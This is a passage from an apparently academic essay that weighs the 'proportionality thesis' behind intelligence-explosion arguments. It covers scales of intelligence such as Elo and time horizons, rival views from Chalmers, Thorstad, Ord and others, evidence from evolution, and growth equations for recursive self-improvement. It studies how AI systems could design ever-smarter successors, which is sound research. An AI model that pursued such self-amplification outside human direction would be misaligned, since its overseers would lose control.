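Some changes of scale are harmless to the thesis. If we square every score, a gain of 10% becomes a gain of 21%, but this happens to designers and designs alike, so the thesis stays true if it was true before. The same goes for raising scores to any other positive power. Defenders therefore don't need exactly the right scale, because any positive power of it will do. A logarithm changes the scores more drastically than any power does.

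Rescaling can also make the thesis true where it ought to fail. With a design elasticity of 0.5, humans at 100 were followed by machines at 110, 115.4 and 118.2, approaching a ceiling of 121. If we instead measure each system by 1/ln(121/G), humans score 5.2 and the machines score 10.5, 21 and 42. This score doubles every generation and rises without limit, as the proof requires. After seven generations it has risen more than a hundredfold, but the machine is only at 120.8 on the old scale.

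Chalmers guards against this by requiring that the multiple he uses for superintelligence, such as 100 times the human level, be large enough to reasonably count as superintelligence. On a suitable scale, therefore, gains in design ability must be proportionate to gains in intelligence, and a large multiple must amount to intelligence far beyond ours. It is easy to invent a scale that meets only one of these conditions.

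### Chess ratings

Chess offers a real example of the same problem. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to take 64% of the points, with a draw counting as half a point each. The difference between two ratings predicts the result. As Ord explains, Elo is really the logarithm of a more basic quantity, which statisticians call Bradley-Terry strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. In symbols,

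Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀(ratio of strengths).

On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. If a program gains 50 points a year, we can describe the same games as showing either linear improvement in Elo or exponential growth in strength, at about 33% a year.

The two scales give very different impressions of how far machines have surpassed humans at chess. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the best program of July 2021 an Elo rating of 3547, compared with 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak, the highest rating any human has reached. The program's rating is 23% higher, but its strength is 46 times as great. The 23% is meaningless because Elo's zero point is arbitrary. We still have to choose between calling the program 665 points better and calling it 46 times as strong.

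The computer scientist Edward Felten based a sceptical argument on chess in a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing capacity and algorithm performance had both grown exponentially for more than 30 years, but the ratings of chess programs had risen almost linearly. Felten asked whether designing machines might be similar, so that exponential gains in intelligence would bring only linear gains in design performance. He modelled this by making the growth rate of intelligence proportional to its logarithm. Intelligence then grows roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. He found such diminishing returns very plausible but accepted that we can't be sure.

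Some readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that an exponentiated rating, which he called ExpElo, makes exactly the same predictions as Elo, and that exponentiating any measure turns linear growth into exponential growth. But he argued that Elo is the natural measure of chess skill. Arpad Elo proposed it long before this debate, chess officials chose it, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

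This is a fairly weak reason to prefer Elo. Classes 200 points wide are also evenly spaced in ratios, since each covers a ratio of strengths of about 3.2. Elo's convenience for ranking people is also little guide to how we should measure the design of machines. The choice of scale can change the growth rate without changing when any machine arrives. In Felten's model, intelligence grows as T log T, which is barely faster than linear. If we exponentiate it, it grows roughly as T to the power T, which is faster than any exponential.

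The analogy is also weak because computing power and chess skill are different things, so we can choose a separate scale for each. The thesis compares a designer's intelligence with that of its design, so we must use the same scale for both. A logarithmic relationship between computing power and Elo doesn't carry over to that comparison without further argument.

Felten also pointed out that chess skill has a ceiling on any scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a player makes one error every two games. Even against a perfect opponent, this player draws the error-free half of the games and so takes at least 25% of the points, which puts perfect play no more than about 200 Elo points higher. He cited an estimate by Ken Regan that perfect play would rate around 3600. If that is right, a perfect player would be only about 62 times as strong as Carlsen at his peak, and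 no player could be 100 times as strong.

One reader, Sami Liedes, replied that we only have an ordering of players, so any numbers we attach to it are arbitrary. Felten thought this was arguably correct for chess, but said that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

Even with error rates, the apparent pace of progress depends on how we express them. If errors fall from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1%, accuracy rises from 92% to 96%, 98% and 99%, which looks like diminishing returns. But the average number of decisions per error rises from 12.5 to 25, 50 and 100, which looks like exponential growth. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten calculated the benefit of falling error rates, assuming that every right answer has the same value and every wrong answer has the same lower value. The benefit rises sharply once AI overtakes humans,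 then levels off as errors become rare. He allowed that better answers might be worth more if they also helped with other tasks, as they would when the task is designing better designers.

### Exponential computing power and linear performance

Thorstad makes a broader version of the argument from chess. He argues that intelligence grows more slowly than processing speed and memory, so exponential growth in these need not bring exponential growth in intelligence. His main evidence comes from Thompson and colleagues, who studied two games and three practical applications. The table gives the improvement associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

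| Application | Improvement with ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather forecasts three days ahead | One-third of a degree |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points in the success rate |

Thompson and colleagues concluded that linear improvements in these outcomes require exponential increases in computing power. In chess and Go, this conclusion depends on measuring performance in Elo. Ten times the computing power is associated with about four times the playing strength, so strength grows roughly as computing power raised to the power 0.6. That is still less than proportional, so Thorstad's claim of sublinear growth holds in these games. His stronger claim, that exponential growth in computing brings at best linear growth in performance, fails if we measure performance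 by strength.

The protein-folding score and the drilling success rate are capped, so neither could keep growing exponentially. A forecast error can't fall below zero. Suppose it starts at 3 degrees and falls by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in computing power. The first increase removes 11% of the remaining error and the fifth removes 20%, so the returns are increasing in percentage terms. People who use forecasts may still care more about degrees than percentages, but a scale chosen for its practical value need not be a good scale for the ability to design AI.

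Thorstad expects critics to dispute the metrics and invites them to supply others that show consistent exponential growth, though he knew of no plausible ones. Playing strength is one candidate, but he asks for more than exponential growth. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. Thorstad argues that anyone who claims this must name a sense of intelligence in which it is true. They must also explain why intelligence in that sense brings proportional gains in design ability, and why a system a few orders of magnitude above us would have extraordinary powers.

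Thorstad is right to ask defenders to show that large multiples on a general measure of intelligence bring the abilities their argument requires. His demand closely matches the two conditions that Chalmers's argument places on a scale. Playing strength in chess doesn't meet the demand. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019. Over 62 years, that makes them nearly 700,000 times as strong, but it gave them no ability to design better programs.

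Sceptics need to name a scale too. Walsh defines a singularity as exponential growth "in an appropriate and reasonable scale", but doesn't specify one. Thorstad says "the relevant notion of intelligence" grows sublinearly, but this is also hard to assess until we know which notion is relevant.

Researchers have begun to build general scales of AI capability, but these rest on assumptions of their own. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale and assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Ten times the compute then adds the same number of points at every level. This pattern is part of the model, so we can't also use it as evidence of diminishing returns. (Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, raises the same question of scale.)

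The main model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also assumes that better algorithms add the same number of points at any compute budget. The paper notes that they could instead make capability rise more steeply with compute, so the same advance would add more points for a developer with more compute. The difference matters for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because capability would have to rise a great deal with little or no extra hardware.

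### Measures that go to infinity together

Ord distinguishes two problems with measuring intelligence. People disagree about what it is, and even if they agreed on how to rank every AI system, they would still have to decide what numbers to assign. He shows that some conclusions don't depend on the choice of numbers.

Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if either has a finite-time singularity, meaning that it becomes infinite at a finite time, so does the other. Suppose a measure reaches 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and 1,000 after 0.999 years, and becomes infinite after exactly one year. Its logarithm to base 10 is only 1, 2 and 3 at those times, but it also passes every finite number before the year is over.

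Growth without a singularity can still be faster on one measure than on a similar one. If a measure grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. If it grows faster than exponentially, its logarithm may grow only exponentially. So among similar measures, whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the measure, but whether it has a singularity does not.

Ord's idea also helps with Chalmers's proof, even though that proof counts generations and doesn't require a singularity. If every generation gains 10% on the original scale, the thesis is false on the logarithmic scale, but scores rise without limit on both scales, so the conclusion that intelligence has no ceiling holds on both. It doesn't hold on the scale G/(1 + G), which is not similar to G because it never exceeds 1.

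Agreement about infinity is of limited help, since real growth will presumably stop somewhere. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, and we can't use similar measures to determine whether ten doublings would make a system superintelligent.

Measures that are not similar can disagree even about whether a singularity happens. Ord borrows the term "coordinate singularity" from physics, where it means an infinity that comes from how people describe something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that a different choice of coordinates removes it.

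His example for AI is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system's accuracy on a type of task rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. If each task takes an hour, the mean time between failures rises from 10 hours to 100 and then to 1,000. If accuracy reaches 100%, the time between failures becomes infinite, which is possible because it only means that the system has stopped making mistakes on that type of task.

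Ord thinks that the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, are rather like this. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. An infinite horizon on routine professional computer tasks would mean only that a system could do such tasks perfectly, however long they were. It might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. So although horizons on these tasks have grown exponentially, and perhaps faster, they don't seem to be the kind of metric that Thorstad asked for.

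Besides this theoretical limit, there is a practical one. The version Ord discusses uses tasks that take humans no more than 16 hours, and METR says it can't be used to estimate longer horizons. Ord concludes that time horizons are probably the wrong tool for tracking an intelligence explosion. They are still useful for showing how much work AI can do unaided, but when the horizon doubles, intelligence or design ability does not necessarily double too.

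### Proposals for a natural scale

Hutter warns that a change of scale can make intelligence appear to explode. He imagines a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily towards 1, the score for perfect play. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the program's score goes to infinity as its play approaches perfection. He finds the original scale more plausible. A program that improves from 0.998 to 0.999 has become only slightly better at chess, although its transformed score has doubled from 500 to 1,000.

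For intelligence in general, Hutter favours the 0-to-1 measure on which AIXI scores highest, which gives more weight to performance in simpler environments. Only a system that scores 0.01 or less could improve a hundredfold on this measure, and nobody knows how humans would score. Hutter also admits that a tiny advantage near the top might decide which agents survive or hold power. If so, equal differences in score could have very unequal consequences. The measure also ignores how much computation a system uses.

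Hutter adds that an explosion might look different to different observers. If someone sped up a simulated society and its surroundings equally, its members would notice no change in themselves. People outside would see activity too fast to follow, and eventually perhaps just noise. He suggests that the best way to decide whether intelligence has exploded is to clarify what intelligence is.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects a single absolute scale for all possible minds. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a chosen range of tasks. Leaving out the averaging over different courses of training, his formula is

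intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. Generalisation difficulty is how much the behaviour needed in the test differs from both what the system started with and the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. Priors are the relevant information built into the system, and experience is the new relevant information it receives while learning. A chess program that starts with expert knowledge, or trains on millions of games, can therefore be very skilled without being very intelligent.

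A scale of learning efficiency comes closer than Hutter's measure to giving "proportionate" a meaning. Other things being equal, a system that reaches the same skill with half as much information is twice as intelligent. On this scale, the thesis is that if one designer learns 10% more efficiently than another, it can design a system that learns at least 10% more efficiently than the best system the other can design. This claim is definite, but nobody has established whether it is true.

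Chollet's scale has three drawbacks for this purpose. The choice of tasks and their values is subjective, as he acknowledges, and different choices could change the ratios. He also holds that a fair comparison requires systems that can learn the same tasks and reach the same fixed level of skill. A comparison between a machine and humans would therefore exclude abilities that humans could never acquire, which matter most for superintelligence. Finally, the basic formula leaves out computing power, time, energy and the risks of learning, though he suggests that others could add them.

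Computational efficiency is much easier to measure. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much of the same work, so a ratio of 2 has an obvious meaning. Ord notes that many recent models of recursive self-improvement use efficiency for this reason. They treat total AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency, so more efficient AI is equivalent to a larger workforce.

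However, a larger workforce need not be a smarter one. Hutter asks whether a program is more intelligent than another that always gives the same answers but more slowly. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone doesn't count, so under his stipulation it is not. Ord says that models of this kind describe an efficiency explosion or a "labour explosion" but do not model the intelligence explosion itself. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on raising its intelligence. But he doubts that even unlimited efficiency would make current kinds of AI good at everything, especially tasks with no clear way to check answers during training.

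Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a further reason not to treat efficiency as a substitute for intelligence. In his model, greater capability lets AI perform a larger share of the tasks in AI research, while greater efficiency lets it do more of the tasks it can already perform. With fixed computing power and human labour, self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. For example, if AI could write code with a thousandth of the computing power but still couldn't choose good experiments, people would have to choose them, and their pace would limit the research.

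## What reasons have been given for and against the thesis?

Chalmers gave three reasons for the thesis: a small gain in intelligence should bring breakthroughs, small differences between people have led to large differences in what they designed, and there are very many routes to better minds. Thorstad replies that Chalmers relies on evidence from one early moment in computing and confuses intelligence with skill at design. Other defenders have cited human evolution as support, or have argued that a weaker claim would be worrying enough. All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody has measured both intelligence and design ability in the same systems over a wide range.

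### Chalmers's case

Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. But he thinks a 10% gain in intelligence-related capacities is, if anything, likely to lead to "all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs", so that the next generation gains significantly more than 10%.

Thorstad calls this a restatement of the thesis. That is a little harsh, because breakthroughs are at least a possible mechanism. A slightly better designer may have an idea that a slightly worse one would miss, and that idea may improve the next system by far more than the difference between the two designers.

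This supports the thesis only if breakthroughs come often enough. Suppose each one raises design ability by 50% and nothing else raises it. Design ability then keeps pace with intelligence only if a breakthrough comes, on average, with every 50% rise in intelligence. If each breakthrough takes twice as much intelligence as the last, the design elasticity averages about 0.58, below the 1 that the thesis requires. Chalmers doesn't estimate how far apart the breakthroughs would be.

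His second argument uses the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the gap in design capacity between Turing and an average person is relatively small, but that it seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance".

It is hard to get a ratio from this example. If the average person's best design has almost no intelligence, Turing's is many times better even if it is only a primitive calculator, so the example would look equally impressive whatever Turing had built. The comparison also has to leave out children, because Chalmers describes biological reproduction as the standard method of creating human-level intelligence, and by that method an average person can create something far more intelligent than any computer of Turing's day. Chalmers allows the thesis to be restricted to designed systems, which excludes reproduction, but then the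 average person's score is close to zero and the ratio means very little.

The third argument concerns what Chalmers calls intelligence space, the range of all possible minds. A process of small improvements, known as hill-climbing, might get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve even though much better designs exist elsewhere. Chalmers thinks this is less likely because intelligence space has an enormous number of dimensions. As a rough illustration, if a design can change in 20 independent ways, each as likely to help as to harm, the chance that none of them helps is about one in a million.

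Designers can also use what Chalmers calls hill-leaping, which means seeing a favourable area some distance away and going straight to it. For example, an engineer can replace a program of hand-written rules with a network that learns from examples. Natural selection can't make such leaps because every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce.

Chalmers complained in 2012 that McDermott had not addressed this argument, and Thorstad doesn't discuss it in his reply to Chalmers. It deserves an answer, but it mainly supports the claim that machines will still be able to find better designs. The thesis also requires the improvements to stay large. In the series 110, 115.5, 118.4, every machine finds a better design, but the gains shrink so quickly that the series has a ceiling. A space with many dimensions also contains many wrong directions, so good changes could be plentiful but slow to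 find.

Hill-leaping is relevant to the size of the gains because a more intelligent designer can probably see further. But if it sees 10% further, we don't know how much better the best design in view will be. Chalmers says that evaluating the thesis requires "careful reflection on the structure of intelligence space", and he devotes one paragraph to this.

He argues more convincingly that intelligence greater than ours is possible. He finds it very unlikely that evolution has come close to the limits of possible computation, since it has explored so little of that space. He also agrees with McDermott that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence sufficient for civilisation were also the highest level possible. These are good reasons to doubt that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, but they don't show how quickly the gains would shrink as intelligence increased.

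### The evidence is local

A sceptic can accept everything Chalmers says about Turing and still reject the thesis. Thorstad leaves open the possibility that the thesis held at some point in the history of AI, but he denies that it will keep holding through a long process of self-improvement. He argues that one observation can't show that it will, because it gives only one point on a curve.

He adds that the example of Turing favours Chalmers because Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries, used up resources or run into bottlenecks. Early research often has constant or even increasing returns, so sceptics would also expect high returns in Turing's day.

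Even a long run of data can be local in this sense. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad notes that economic models describe much of the century's growth as exponential or faster. One model, published in 1960, implied that population would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. But the United Nations projection he cites shows population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

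A less local argument could compare designers at several widely separated levels of intelligence. Researchers would give each designer the same starting knowledge, computers and amount of time, then measure the best system it produced. If the thesis is true, the ratio of design ability to intelligence should never fall from one level to the next. This would in effect be a swap test that also measured the designers' intelligence.

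Such a study could cover only the systems that exist. Suppose that an explosion requires a hundredfold rise in intelligence, and that each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, so the rise takes 49 generations. Data from the first ten would cover a 2.6-fold rise, and defenders of the thesis would have to extrapolate over the remaining 39. They would have purely empirical evidence for the whole range only when the explosion was nearly complete.

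The other kind of argument would give a reason why returns should hold up at every level. For example, someone might show that each new method can be combined with all the earlier ones, so that new possible improvements appear as fast as researchers use them up. Chalmers attempts an argument of this kind in his remarks on intelligence space. Thorstad passes over these remarks and treats the Turing example as Chalmers's only support for the thesis. His charge of locality is correct for that example, but not for hill-leaping, which isn't tied to any one moment in history. However, the hill-leaping argument is vague about quantities.

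Sceptics face the same difficulty, since nobody has observed diminishing returns above the human level either. Thorstad answers that the burden of proof falls more heavily on those who predict an intelligence explosion. He regards their claim as extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before we look at the evidence, and he thinks it needs extraordinary evidence. He also gives general reasons to expect diminishing returns, such as physical limits and the tendency of ideas to become harder to find.

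This argument is more convincing against an intelligence explosion than against the thesis. An explosion requires many conditions to hold at once, including short generations and enough resources, while the thesis requires only that design ability rise at least as fast as intelligence. If we had no idea whether the design elasticity was above or below 1, it would be odd to call "above 1" an extraordinary claim. The thesis is more demanding in claiming that the elasticity stays that high while intelligence rises a hundredfold, and Thorstad is right to want more than an anecdote as evidence for that.

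### The slide from intelligence to design ability

Thorstad's second objection is that Chalmers equivocates between intelligence and the ability to design it. The thesis says that more intelligence brings more design ability, but Chalmers's example starts from a difference in design ability between Turing and an average person and ends with a difference in the intelligence of what they designed. Thorstad says this matters because plenty of people in Turing's day surpassed him in intelligence but were far worse at designing intelligent machines. If so, intelligence alone can't explain Turing's success.

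Chalmers can reply by replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout, because his proof works for any self-amplifying capacity. The thesis is then that if one designer is 10% better at designing than another, it can create a designer at least 10% better than the best one the other can create.

Thorstad considers this substitution and argues that the revised example fails for two reasons. First, it isn't obvious that the systems Turing designed had any design ability, since early computers could carry out calculations but couldn't design better computers. Second, it isn't obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing and the average person was small. If we judge design ability by results, designing a computer is good evidence that Turing's was far above average.

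He is right on both counts, and the second leads to a further problem. The substituted version fails if we measure design ability by what a designer can produce. The proof needs a system that can create another with a higher score than its own, but if each system's score is the score of the best system it could create, the two scores are always equal. Defenders therefore need a separate measure of design ability, such as performance on a fixed set of engineering problems, and it is then an open question whether better scores lead to better successors.

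So the substitution removes the equivocation from the argument but leaves it without its evidence.

### Can a smarter system be a worse designer?

Chalmers lists this among the ways the thesis could fail. Read strictly, the thesis is false for humans if even one person is a worse designer than someone less intelligent. If Thorstad is right about Turing's contemporaries, there were many such cases.

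Suppose that design ability is intelligence multiplied by a factor for training, taste and interest in the subject, and that this factor varies randomly between 0.5 and 2. A designer who is 10% more intelligent than another will often be worse at design, but one who is 100 times as intelligent will be at least 25 times as good, even if that designer has the lowest factor and the other has the highest. Such variation can therefore make the thesis false at almost every step without weakening the conclusion much. It should also matter less among AI systems than among people, because developers can give two systems the same training, while nobody could give Turing's interests to a colleague.

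The serious danger is that the factor falls systematically as intelligence rises. This could happen if developers selected each generation for success on tests that had less and less to do with research, or if design came to depend on something other than intelligence, such as access to experiments. Wang and colleagues found weak correlations between coding scores and descendants' results, which is a reason to be wary of such tests but not evidence of a trend.

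Walsh accuses believers in a singularity of confusing intelligence with the ability to improve it. *The Singularity May Be Near* reports that he quotes, as an example, a sentence in which Chalmers predicts that if we produce AI by machine learning, we will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and so create AI+. The example doesn't suit Walsh's objection well, because the improving is done by human researchers, who have already shown some ability to improve learning algorithms. The objection applies better to the next step, where AI+ has to design its own successor and Chalmers relies on the thesis.

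A result from mathematical logic separates intelligence from design ability much more sharply. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) considers machines that reason about mathematics and ranks them by the computable ordinals they know. Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond infinity, and a computable ordinal is one whose ordering a program can describe. Suppose one machine designs another, knows the new machine's code, and knows that the new machine believes no mathematical falsehoods. The designer can work out which ordinals the new machine will ever recognise and construct one larger than all of them. By this measure, the new machine is less intelligent than its designer, however intelligent the designer is.

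If this applied to real AI, design ability would always be below intelligence. The thesis could still be true, as it was in the series 100, 90, 81, but each generation would be less intelligent than the last. There are at least two ways to avoid this conclusion. The paper suggests that two machines could design a third together, with each keeping part of the code secret from the other. Real developers also don't meet the condition about truth, because the companies that build language models have the code but don't know that everything the models accept is true.

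### What separates AI design from teaching?

Chalmers recounts the superteacher parody but leaves the reader to work out how AI design differs from teaching. At least three differences look promising.

An AI system can pass on its code and stored knowledge intact, whereas a teacher's skill has to be taught again to every generation, and some of it gets lost. Suppose that each teacher finds ways to make pupils 10% better, but that pupils absorb only 90% of what they could. Each generation is then 1% worse than the one before, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Copying without such losses helps to explain why AI might take off where teaching doesn't, but it has no bearing on the thesis, because a constant loss of 10% lowers every generation's design ability by the same proportion and so doesn't make the returns diminish.

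AI generations can also be much shorter than generations of teachers. Training a teacher takes decades, so even a real teaching explosion might be too slow for anyone to notice. But the thesis is about the size of the gains, so their speed doesn't affect whether it is true.

The relevant difference is that teachers can't redesign their pupils' brains. Excellent teaching may bring a pupil close to the best that a human brain can do, after which better teaching achieves very little. An AI designer can change the equivalent of the brain by giving its successor a larger network or a different architecture.

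But an AI system has to be able to make such changes. One that only writes better instructions or prepares better training material for a fixed model is in much the same position as a teacher. The agents in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues were roughly in this position, since they rewrote their own code but not the underlying language model.

So this disanalogy removes one cause of diminishing returns but leaves any others in place. People have trained teachers for thousands of years without an explosion, which is fairly good evidence that the proportionality thesis is false for teaching. AI design has no comparable record yet, so the parody can't refute the thesis for AI.

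### Yudkowsky and the evidence from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for evidence over a much longer period in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much is gained each time a mind uses its thinking to make larger, faster or better-designed minds, which can then do more and better thinking. This is broader than the proportionality thesis, because the investment can go into more or faster computers as well as greater intelligence. He proposed that people on each side write down curves relating investment to return, and state which curves they think history has ruled out.

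Human evolution is one of Yudkowsky's main examples. It went from Australopithecus, an early relative of humans with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to Homo erectus and then to modern humans. Yudkowsky points out that the second step did not take ten times as long as the first. He argues that if each further gain in intelligence required exponentially more design effort, evolution should have slowed dramatically, and it didn't.

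Natural selection also did not become a better designer during the process. If a designer of constant ability could keep producing substantial gains, one that improved with each generation should do better. Yudkowsky adds that human economic history understates what such a designer could do, because people have never been able to use the proceeds of farming, science and computing to buy themselves larger brains or faster neurons.

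The argument has an advantage over the Turing example because it covers several million years and a large range of ability. It is evidence against the extreme view that every step towards greater intelligence is vastly harder than the last. But it fits somewhat less than proportional returns as well as it fits proportional ones. Brain volume grew from roughly 450 cubic centimetres in Australopithecus to 900 in later Homo erectus and 1,350 in modern humans. The two increases are equal in absolute terms, but the first is a gain of 100% and the second a gain of 50%. However, brain volume is a poor measure of intelligence, and on a better measure the percentage gains might rise instead.

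The main objection is that no hominid designed its successor. Natural selection did, and it has no intelligence. The thesis relates a designer's intelligence to the intelligence of its best design, but the designer stayed the same throughout this period while its designs changed. Evolution therefore provides some evidence about how hard the steps were, but no direct evidence about how much better a more intelligent designer would be at taking them.

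We could supply the missing part by assuming that design ability rises in line with intelligence, but that is the thesis itself. Without that assumption, the fossils could be the same whether a designer who is 10% more intelligent can produce something 10% better or only 2% better.

Even the lesson about difficulty may not apply to engineers, because a step that was easy for natural selection might be hard for a programmer, or the reverse. For example, animals repair their own wounds, which few machines can do, but no animal has evolved wheels to travel on.

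The evidence from evolution is also subject to a selection effect. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, whose commentary Chalmers discusses, pointed out that intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and that we would find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved in any case. They were discussing whether evolution shows that human-level AI is achievable, but the worry applies here too. Only a lineage that got through all the steps can study its own fossils, so we should expect to find that ours did, however hard the steps usually are. Chalmers accepts that intelligence in other lineages, such as octopuses, is evidence free of this bias. But octopuses are far less intelligent than humans, so they provide little evidence about the later steps.

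### How much of the thesis does a singularity need?

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer the recent critics partly by defending a weaker claim. In *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), they take the singularity hypothesis to be that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They argue that a weak version of this hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as a strong one, has considerably stronger arguments behind it and faces much weaker objections. They also defend strong growth assumptions, using evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model of when such growth would occur.

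How closely the proportionality thesis must hold for a singularity to occur depends on how far intelligence has to rise. The table gives a rough estimate based on the formula G′ = cG^e. It shows the value that the design elasticity, e, must exceed for the ceiling on intelligence to lie above a given target, assuming every system builds the best successor it can.

| Required rise in intelligence | Elasticity needed if the first gain is 10% | Elasticity needed if the first gain is 50% |
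|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 3-fold | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 10-fold | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 100-fold | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Thorstad attacks a strong hypothesis, which involves growth that accelerates until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That puts it in the last two rows, which require almost the whole thesis if the first gain is 10%. Growth that accelerates even in percentage terms requires more than the thesis guarantees, because with an elasticity of exactly 1, every generation gains the same percentage and the growth rate rises only if the generations get shorter.

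A weaker hypothesis might require only a rapid rise to two or three times the human level. If the first AI researchers to surpass humans did so by a wide margin, such a rise could happen even if returns were far below proportional. An elasticity of 0.63 is less than proportional, since a 10% gain in intelligence brings only about a 6% gain in design ability.

Thorstad's complaint about local evidence has much less force against this weaker claim. The claim concerns the next few generations, so evidence from the recent past is more relevant, and returns that fall later wouldn't refute it. His complaint about equivocation is as strong as before, because if greater intelligence brought no design ability at all, even a twofold rise would have to come from something else.

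Whether so small a rise would be worth worrying about depends largely on the scale, since "three times as intelligent" has no agreed meaning. It also depends on how fast the systems run and how many there are. Chalmers had already suggested that, even with diminishing returns, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also rely on the number of systems, since they model extra copies of an AI researcher as roughly equivalent to extra researchers. Many fast copies of a system only slightly better than the best human researchers could change the world a great deal, even if none of them could design anything much more intelligent than itself.

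## Which growth equations give an explosion, steady growth or a ceiling?

In the simplest growth equation for AI, the outcome depends on one number, the growth exponent p:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a positive constant. If p is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite time. If p is 1, A grows at a steady percentage rate, and if p is below 1, the percentage rate keeps falling. No value of p produces a ceiling, so a model with a ceiling needs an extra term.

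Recent research on intelligence explosions often uses equations of this kind instead of Chalmers's sequence of AI generations. The equations treat progress as continuous and include time, which the proportionality thesis leaves out.

### The growth exponent

A 1% rise in A raises the speed of progress by about p%. With p = 2, doubling A makes progress four times as fast. With p = 0, the speed of progress doesn't depend on A.

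If p = 1, the solution is exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. For any other p, the solution is

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt.

When p is below 1, the right-hand side grows for ever, and so does A, eventually in line with t² if p is 0.5 and with t⁵ if p is 0.8. When p is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks, and A becomes infinite when it reaches zero. This happens at

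t* = A₀^(1−p) / ((p − 1)k).

Aghion, Jones and Jones use the same equation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* to model an AI that works on improving itself, but they write p as 1 + φ.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If p is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling is 13% shorter than the one before, and the whole infinite series takes about 7.7 years. If p is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

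| Growth exponent (p) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long | 1,023 years | never ends |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | never ends |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | never ends |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | never ends |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 | half as long | 2.0 years | 2 years |

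Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become literally infinite. People who use these models typically think the curve could fit well over a large range of capability before something stops the growth.

The exponent also doesn't determine how fast growth is at the start. With p = 0.8 and a first doubling of one month, a thousandfold rise takes 20 months. With p = 1.2 and a first doubling of ten years, it takes 58 years. Most people would call only the first case an explosion, even though it has no finite-time singularity and the second does.

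Real progress would not follow a power law exactly, and a singularity doesn't require it to. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* that the speed of progress only has to stay at or above kA^p for some p greater than 1. The formula for t* then gives the latest possible date of the singularity.

### Why a low exponent doesn't produce a ceiling

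The thesis guarantees at least exponential growth under three assumptions: A measures intelligence, every generation takes the same short time, and a system's design ability is the intelligence of what it can build in that time. The ratio of design ability to intelligence is then 1 + aA^(p−1), where p is the growth exponent and a is k times the length of a generation. The thesis holds, meaning that this ratio never falls as A rises, if and only if p is at least 1.

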